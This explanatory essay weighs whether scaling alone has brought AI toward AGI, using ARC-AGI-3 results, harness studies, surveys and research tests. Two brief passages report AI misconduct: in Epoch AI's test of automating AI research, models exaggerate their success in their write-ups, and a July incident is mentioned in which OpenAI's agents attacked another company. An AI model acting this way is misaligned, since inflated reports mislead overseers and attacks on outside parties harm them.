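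A supporter of scaling can answer that a company needs to train a model only once. If 10,000 hours of practice make it excellent at programming, and the company can afford the same for every other important skill, slow learning may not matter much. This argument holds only for skills that companies can list and train for in advance, not for a new employee's first week, a rare disease or a research question nobody has asked before. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence to pursue his own approach, but he declined to tell Patel how he hoped to improve generalisation.

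### Continual learning

Even a system that learns quickly may not retain what it learns. A new employee gradually picks up the firm's habits, but a standard language model has the same parameters after its thousandth conversation as before its first.

Engineers cannot simply leave the training on, because new learning tends to overwrite old, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A tiny network might multiply two inputs by two weights and add the results. If both weights are 1, it correctly outputs 2 when both inputs are 1. Suppose it is then trained only on a new example, in which the first input is 1, the second is 0, and the correct output is 3. The first weight rises to 3, and the second stays at 1 because its input was 0. The network now gets the new example right but outputs 4 for the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both examples, and training would find them if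 the old example stayed in the training data.

Rehearsing old material can reduce forgetting in a large model, but it takes a lot of computation when that material is most of the internet. Researchers at Google have tried a different remedy called nested learning, in which some parts of the network change quickly and others slowly, so that learning something new need not disturb the whole network at once.

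A harness offers a cheaper substitute by letting the model write notes and read them later. Notes work well for facts, such as a customer's address, but less well for skills that are hard to put into words. A long file of notes also takes time to read and may contain mistakes. Whether notes are enough depends on the job. A person who forgot everything overnight but kept a perfect diary probably couldn't learn the violin, but could do a good deal of office work.

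### Symbols and rules

Gary Marcus thinks neural networks need help with abstract rules. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he described a simple network trained to copy binary numbers. Its training examples were all even, so they ended in 0. When he tested it on 1111, it produced 1110. People who see the same examples usually infer the rule "repeat the input", which works for any number. The network had learned each digit separately, and for the last digit it had learned to write 0.

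The rule works because it contains a variable, a placeholder that anything can fill. Ordinary programs use variables, and Marcus wants to combine such programs with neural networks, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. In DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, a language model suggests a point or line to add to a diagram, and a program with exact rules works out everything that follows from it.

Modern language models copy unfamiliar strings easily because their design includes a mechanism for carrying information from one place in the text to another. Marcus's example therefore does not show that all networks are unable to learn rules. It does support his broader point that the right structure can succeed where more examples of the same kind would not, since a million more even numbers would not have taught his network to copy an odd one.

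His position allows for much scaling. A company can enlarge its model and also give it a calculator, a proof checker and a way to run code. People would then disagree about how much credit belongs to the model and how much to the tools, as they already do about the harness.

### Do more agents make AI more intelligent?

Companies can also scale by running many agents at once. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (October 2026) that this adds speed more than intelligence. A large team can solve many problems sooner, he says, but on harder problems each extra agent soon adds very little, and beyond some point more agents may add nothing.

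If one agent has a 1% chance of solving a problem, there is a 63% chance that at least one of a hundred independent agents will solve it. But if the problem requires an idea that the model cannot produce, even a million copies will fail. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so their attempts are less independent than those of a hundred different people. And unless somebody can recognise the right answer, it may go unnoticed among the wrong ones.

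Toby Ord has tried to measure how much efficiency is lost when AI agents work in parallel. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that Ord found a team of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to do equally well, though it could in theory finish in half the time. Using ten times as many agents helped only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. If that ratio held at every scale, a million agents would do only as well as one agent with between 700 and 16,000 times as many tokens. Ord had hoped for even weaker returns, because he thinks they would make a runaway acceleration of AI research less likely.

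Naam also cites research at OpenAI, where tokens per researcher rose 124-fold but experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the number of experiments also depends on how many chips are free to run them. It does illustrate a limit that Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* examines for research in general. Extra researchers help only if they can work at the same time. If each experiment takes a week and its result determines the next one, ten experiments take ten weeks however many agents are available.

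Organising AI agents better could improve the returns. Mollick (2026) writes in *The Dot and the Swarm* that he had expected people to spend years working out how to manage groups of agents, much as they learned to build companies. He now thinks he was wrong, because the agents learned to organise the work themselves, and he considers this another case of Sutton's Bitter Lesson. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggests that agents which cooperate well could achieve more than Ord's figures imply.

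Many people credit OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof to a large team of agents, which seems to count against Naam. OpenAI could test whether the team contributed more than speed by giving a single agent the same problem and the same total number of tokens.

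## The evidence on whether scale has been enough

### What researchers expected

In early 2025, before most of the results in this section, a widely quoted survey found that AI researchers doubted scaling would produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) ran the survey for a report on the future of the field and received 475 responses. About two-thirds of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

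Salvaggio reports in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025) that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. A similar majority, 77%, prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over "the direct pursuit of AGI".

The phrase "current AI approaches" covers more than language models and doesn't specify which kind of scaling is meant. The first models trained to reason at length had already appeared, and respondents may have disagreed about whether these counted as a current approach. AAAI also let people choose which topics to answer questions on. Only 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% the questions on robots, so the 76% probably represents fewer than 475 people.

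Salvaggio takes the result as a reason to doubt that AGI is near, but the question was about method, not timing. Someone who agrees with Hassabis that AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs could answer "unlikely" and still expect AGI within a few years. The 77% is also weaker evidence against pursuing AGI than it seems, because OpenAI would say that it wants both AGI and an acceptable balance of risk and benefit.

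On another AAAI question relevant to the harness, about 62% of respondents thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, using explicit rules.

### Puzzles that test learning

François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are a useful check on these expectations because he designed them to resist scaling. He wanted to test whether a system can learn something new, so he tried to make recall useless. Each puzzle in the first version, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and people take about 30 seconds on average to solve one.

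The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse for years, even as they grew much larger. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. At the end of that year, OpenAI's o3, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, scored 76%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation that introduced the latest version, reports that models without this kind of reasoning still did poorly on the 2019 puzzles in March 2026.

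This is some of the best evidence against relying on pre-training alone, but the comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had also trained o3 on published ARC puzzles. ARC Prize suspects that later models had far more of this training. While solving a puzzle presented as a grid of numbers, Google's Gemini 3 referred to the colours ARC uses for those numbers, although the prompt included neither the colours nor the test's name. A company can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions, which removes much of the need to learn anything new during the test. The best models now score over 95% on both the 2019 puzzles and a harder set from 2025, and such training may explain part of that.

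ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. ARC Prize published 25 of them as a demonstration and kept 110 private. The private games are harder and deliberately different, so that practice on the public ones helps less.

In LS20, one of the public games, the system receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a handful of possible actions, with no explanation of what the actions do or how to win. *OPINE-World* (2026) names the things a player has to discover, including a key, a rotator, a door and walls. The player carries the key and turns it by touching the rotator, and the door accepts the key only when it has the right shape. Later levels add a device that changes the key's colour, a limited supply of energy, and refuelling points that work only once. A program that presses buttons at random wins the first level about once in 355 attempts.

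ARC Prize scores each level that a system completes by the formula

min(1.15, h/a)²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline, and a is the number the system took. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The limit of 1.15 allows a little extra credit for beating the baseline, which can make up for a slower level in the same game. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the second counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on. A system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and fails the fourth scores 6/15, or 40%. The final score is the average across all the games.

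A score of 25% could therefore mean that a system won every game at half the baseline's efficiency, or that it played a quarter of the games perfectly and failed the rest. The human baseline is also better than a typical person's performance. ARC Prize ranked the people who finished each level and used the result of someone slightly above the middle, such as the third best of five. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

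### From 0.5% to 100%

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, no leading model scored more than 0.5% on the private games used to test commercial models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by two models that did no better. In one common failure, a model understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole.

ARC Prize's *Results* lists what happened next. The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from a separate analysis by ARC Prize.

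| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on private games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, harness suited to OpenAI's models | 99.9% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's list shows the higher of Astra's two scores, so the 100% in November probably also comes from the more favourable harness.

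By mid-November, models from Google and Anthropic had passed 97%, but smaller models had not kept up. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 96.5% on the 2019 puzzles and 82% on the 2025 set, but less than 3% on ARC-AGI-3. Success on the earlier tests evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can explore an unfamiliar game.

ARC Prize did not call Astra AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. But ARC Prize had stated when it released the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals,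 and many other problems have neither. Chollet's comments at the time were consistent with this. He said that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, Semafor reported, but he didn't say it would mean AGI had been reached.

Chollet changed his view of how fast AI was improving. He had expected a leading model to master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on how directly companies targeted it, and it took about six months. A comment in kibae's forum thread *GPT-6 Astra* quotes him as saying that progress was about twice as fast as he had anticipated, and that the new models would "challenge the views of AI" people had formed from older ones. He had less reason to give up his main claim about scaling, because it concerned pre-training and Astra's training included much more than that. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he wrote that large-scale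 pre-training had "plateaued on true generalization".

### Better models or better harnesses?

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July puzzled OpenAI. The model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding mathematical problem, and had finished a Pokémon game, yet it made almost no progress in games that members of the public could win. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the official harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record reached 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

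OpenAI changed the harness to keep the model's reasoning and to summarise the record instead of cutting it. On the public games, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much. It used less computing power, so an increase in computing can't explain the improvement.

Ted Sanders, who co-wrote OpenAI's article, estimated in the same forum thread that GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored roughly 30% on the private games with these settings. His estimate makes it possible to compare the effect of a better model with that of a better harness:

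| | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 30% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Replacing the model added about 55 points in the standard harness and about 70 in the other. Replacing the harness added about 22 points for the older model and 37 for the newer. Both changes helped, but replacing the model helped more. The newer model also gained more from being able to keep its reasoning.

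ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did before each action. In the standard harness, it scored 35.2% with reasoning set to "none", 17.5% at "low" and 62.7% at the maximum, so more inference compute seemed to help a lot, though not consistently. With the Provider Adapter, the score was 96.7% at "none" and 98.6% at the maximum. Extra reasoning apparently helped most when the model had to keep rediscovering what it had already worked out. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, less than the $26,000 for the best run in the standard harness. That was still about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 for each one they finished.

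A more elaborate harness can do much more for an unchanged model. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that one raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 85.1% on the public games. The most detailed study is by Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*. Their harness has the model write down its understanding of a game as a computer program, much as a scientist writes down a theory, and then takes it through four steps:

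1. The model writes a program that predicts what each action will do.
2. The harness runs the program on every move made so far and reports where its predictions were wrong, so that the model can correct it.
3. The model searches inside the program for a series of actions that should reach a goal. This uses up no moves in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as something unexpected happens.

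With this harness, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the public games and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7%. With their makers' ordinary programming harnesses, which let a model keep notes and run code, they scored 58.7% and 62.3% respectively. The improvement therefore came from how the harness organised the work as well as from access to tools.

Zeng and colleagues then removed one part of the harness at a time and tested a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten hardest public games. The model scored 72.9% with the full harness, 58.8% when it described the game in prose instead of a program, 59.2% without the search for plans, and 52.4% without the check on each action. On the fifth level of LS20, the version without the search had a program that correctly predicted all 252 earlier moves, but the model had to work out the route itself and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full harness.

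These results support Gary Marcus's view that much of the recent progress comes from adding symbolic methods to neural networks. The score rose by dozens of points without any change to the model's parameters. But the harness doesn't contain the rules of any game, so the model has to discover them and write the program. Opus 4.8 did this less well than Fable 5.

Scores on the public games can also mislead, because people can design a harness around games they have seen. In an early test by ARC Prize, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another game. For this reason, ARC Prize doesn't treat public scores as evidence of progress towards AGI. Zeng and colleagues partly address this concern by trying their harness on a different test, DiG-bench, in which players discover the hidden rules of text games. The harness raised GPT-6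 Astra's wins from 11 to 19 out of 21 games at medium effort, and from 19 to 21 at maximum effort.

As models improve, they seem to need such a harness less. *Tycho* (2026) tested four newer models on the public games, and all of them reached the top of the scale even without an explicit program. The GPT-6.2 models wrote and used such programs on their own, which cut their actions by 2–6%. Claude models wrote them only when the harness prompted them to, and then used 6–14% fewer actions at about three times the cost. ARC Prize saw similar behaviour in Astra, which invented a compact notation for tracking objects and, when it could run code, wrote its own tools, including a maze solver.

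ARC Prize had predicted something like this, pointing out that writing out reasoning step by step began as a trick outsiders used with GPT-3, before OpenAI trained models to do it by themselves. This fits Sutton's Bitter Lesson, but a defender of symbolic methods can answer that the newer models succeed by writing explicit rules, so they still use symbols even if no engineer supplied them. The 62% in AAAI's survey who expected human-level reasoning to be at least half symbolic could claim some support from this, though supporters of scaling could claim as much because a neural network writes the symbols.

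### What changed inside the models

It is harder to say what made the newer models better. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, without separating their contributions. In the forum thread, commenters repeated unconfirmed reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which means passing information through some layers several times before producing a word. If the reports are right, part of the gain came from a new design. Such a model can take more sequential steps without more parameters, which would help with problems like following a ball under five cups.

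Another possible explanation is that companies may have trained their models on large numbers of invented games, as ARC Prize suspects they did with the earlier puzzles. That would count as scaling in the broadest sense, because reinforcement learning on more tasks takes more computing power. But it would make the scores weaker evidence that the models can learn anything new. ARC Prize made its private games unlike the public ones to limit this effect, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed the July record to stronger reasoning.

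So far, clever design has only partly made up for small systems' lack of computing power. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists a score of 16.53 on hidden ARC-AGI-3 games in a competition that allowed each entry one graphics chip, nine hours and no internet connection. The largest commercial models had scored 0.5% or less in March, though on a different set of private games. In 2025 a team from Nvidia won the competition on the second set of puzzles with 24%, using a model of only four billion parameters that kept training during the test. Neither system came close to the best models of late 2026.

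### Mathematics and research

The leading models are strongest where a computer can check their answers. For years the best result on gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. In 2026 Julia Stadlmann reduced that bound to 240. According to the forum thread, OpenAI announced two days later that Astra had reduced it to 186, with a proof that cites her earlier work. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations is a more famous example. By September, its models had also solved nearly all the problems on FrontierMath.

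AI systems have done less well at inventing new ways to train AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that worked as well as a recent human one they had not seen. Each spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both also exaggerated their success in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

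The same two models scored over 96% on the public ARC games with the Schema harness. Both tasks involve forming a theory, testing it and revising it, but a move in a game is quick and its result is immediate. A training experiment takes far longer, and a small improvement may be due to chance. Nobody has shown whether a harness designed for research would help as much as Schema did with the games, so the comparison doesn't prove that the models lack the necessary ability.

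Epoch AI's test is especially relevant to scaling because a system that could invent better methods might remove the limits of its own design. If Sutton is right that AGI needs a new way to learn from experience, scaling could still lead to AGI indirectly, if enough computing power produced a language model that could discover this method. The October 2026 results show that the models tested could not reliably invent better methods, but the next models might, given that the best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 8% to nearly 100% in two months.

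### Robots, cars and lasting memory

LeCun's favourite counterexamples, such as the teenager who learns to drive in a few hours, come from the physical world. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within areas their operators have chosen and prepared for. Household robots face a harder version of the same problem, because every kitchen is different and the robot has to handle wet, fragile and oddly shaped objects.

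The AAAI panel made much the same point as Sutton about systems that only watch in its report's chapter on robots. It thought researchers might already have some or most of the parts needed for a robot with human-level abilities, and saw "no intrinsic obstacles" to building one. It left open whether simulations could ever be realistic enough for most of a robot's training, or whether simulated robots are "doomed to succeed".

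The lag in robotics is good evidence that AI cannot yet do everything people can. It is weaker evidence about scaling, because developers have always had far less data on physical actions than text. A program can attempt a million mathematics problems overnight, but a robot that loads a dishwasher once every ten minutes would need 19 years for a million attempts. A supporter of scaling can say that nobody has properly tried it with robots yet. LeCun can reply that the need for so many attempts supports his argument, since a teenager learns the task with far fewer.

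The ARC games also do little to test continual learning. A model learns about a game while it plays, but its parameters don't change, and in the official tests it has to rely on its notes or preserved reasoning. Zeng and colleagues tested longer play with MazeBench, a game that can last for tens of thousands of moves. GPT-6 Astra reached the median performance of the top 50 human players by storing what it learned as programs. Programs can preserve some skills that written notes can't, though probably not skills like playing the violin.

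Some developers have tried changing the parameters too. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes an agent that keeps adjusting its parameters from one public game to the next. It scored 63.1% in May 2026, ahead of most other entries at the time. The leaderboard doesn't show how well the agent would have done without those adjustments, or whether it retained what it had learned from the first games after playing the last.

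Ordinary work combines several of these difficulties. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes experiments in which AI agents ran a simulated vending machine, organised live events, and managed a real café and a shop, where they dealt with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It concludes that models still struggled with complex real-world tasks, and it treats the gap between their performance on tidy tasks and on messy ones as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI. 80,000 Hours recorded the episode before news broke of the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and therefore before Astra, so the gap may have narrowed since.

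### The three readings of "scale alone"

If scale means only more parameters, the evidence is strongly against it having been enough. GPT-5.6 Sol scored anywhere from 13% to 97% on the same games with the same parameters. Size may still be necessary, because several smaller models remained below 6% on the private games in the autumn of 2026. But they differ from the leading models in training as well as size, so their low scores don't show how much of the gap is due to parameters.

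Pre-training on more data, with more parameters and computing power, has not been enough either. Years of it barely improved language models' scores on the 2019 puzzles, and the large gains came after developers added reinforcement learning and long reasoning. A vastly larger pre-trained model might still succeed without them, but the leading companies are no longer relying on that. Pre-training still matters a lot, because later training has to start from a capable model.

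If "scale" includes computing power for reinforcement learning and for answering, the question is undecided. Much of the progress in 2026 is what supporters of scaling would expect, and models that use more of both kinds of computing power now do things that sceptics recently thought were far away. However, methods and harnesses improved over the same period, and the change that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score reduced computation. No company has published a comparison of two leading models that differ only in computing power. OpenAI could provide one by training a model with the methods behind GPT-5.6 Sol and the computing power behind Astra.

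Neither the successes nor the failures settle whether scale has been enough. Inventing training methods, working in a kitchen and remembering for years may each need a new idea, or AI systems may come to manage them as they did ARC-AGI-3. AAAI's respondents could still be right about "current AI approaches", but it is getting harder to say which approaches those are, because the companies change their methods and enlarge their models at the same time.
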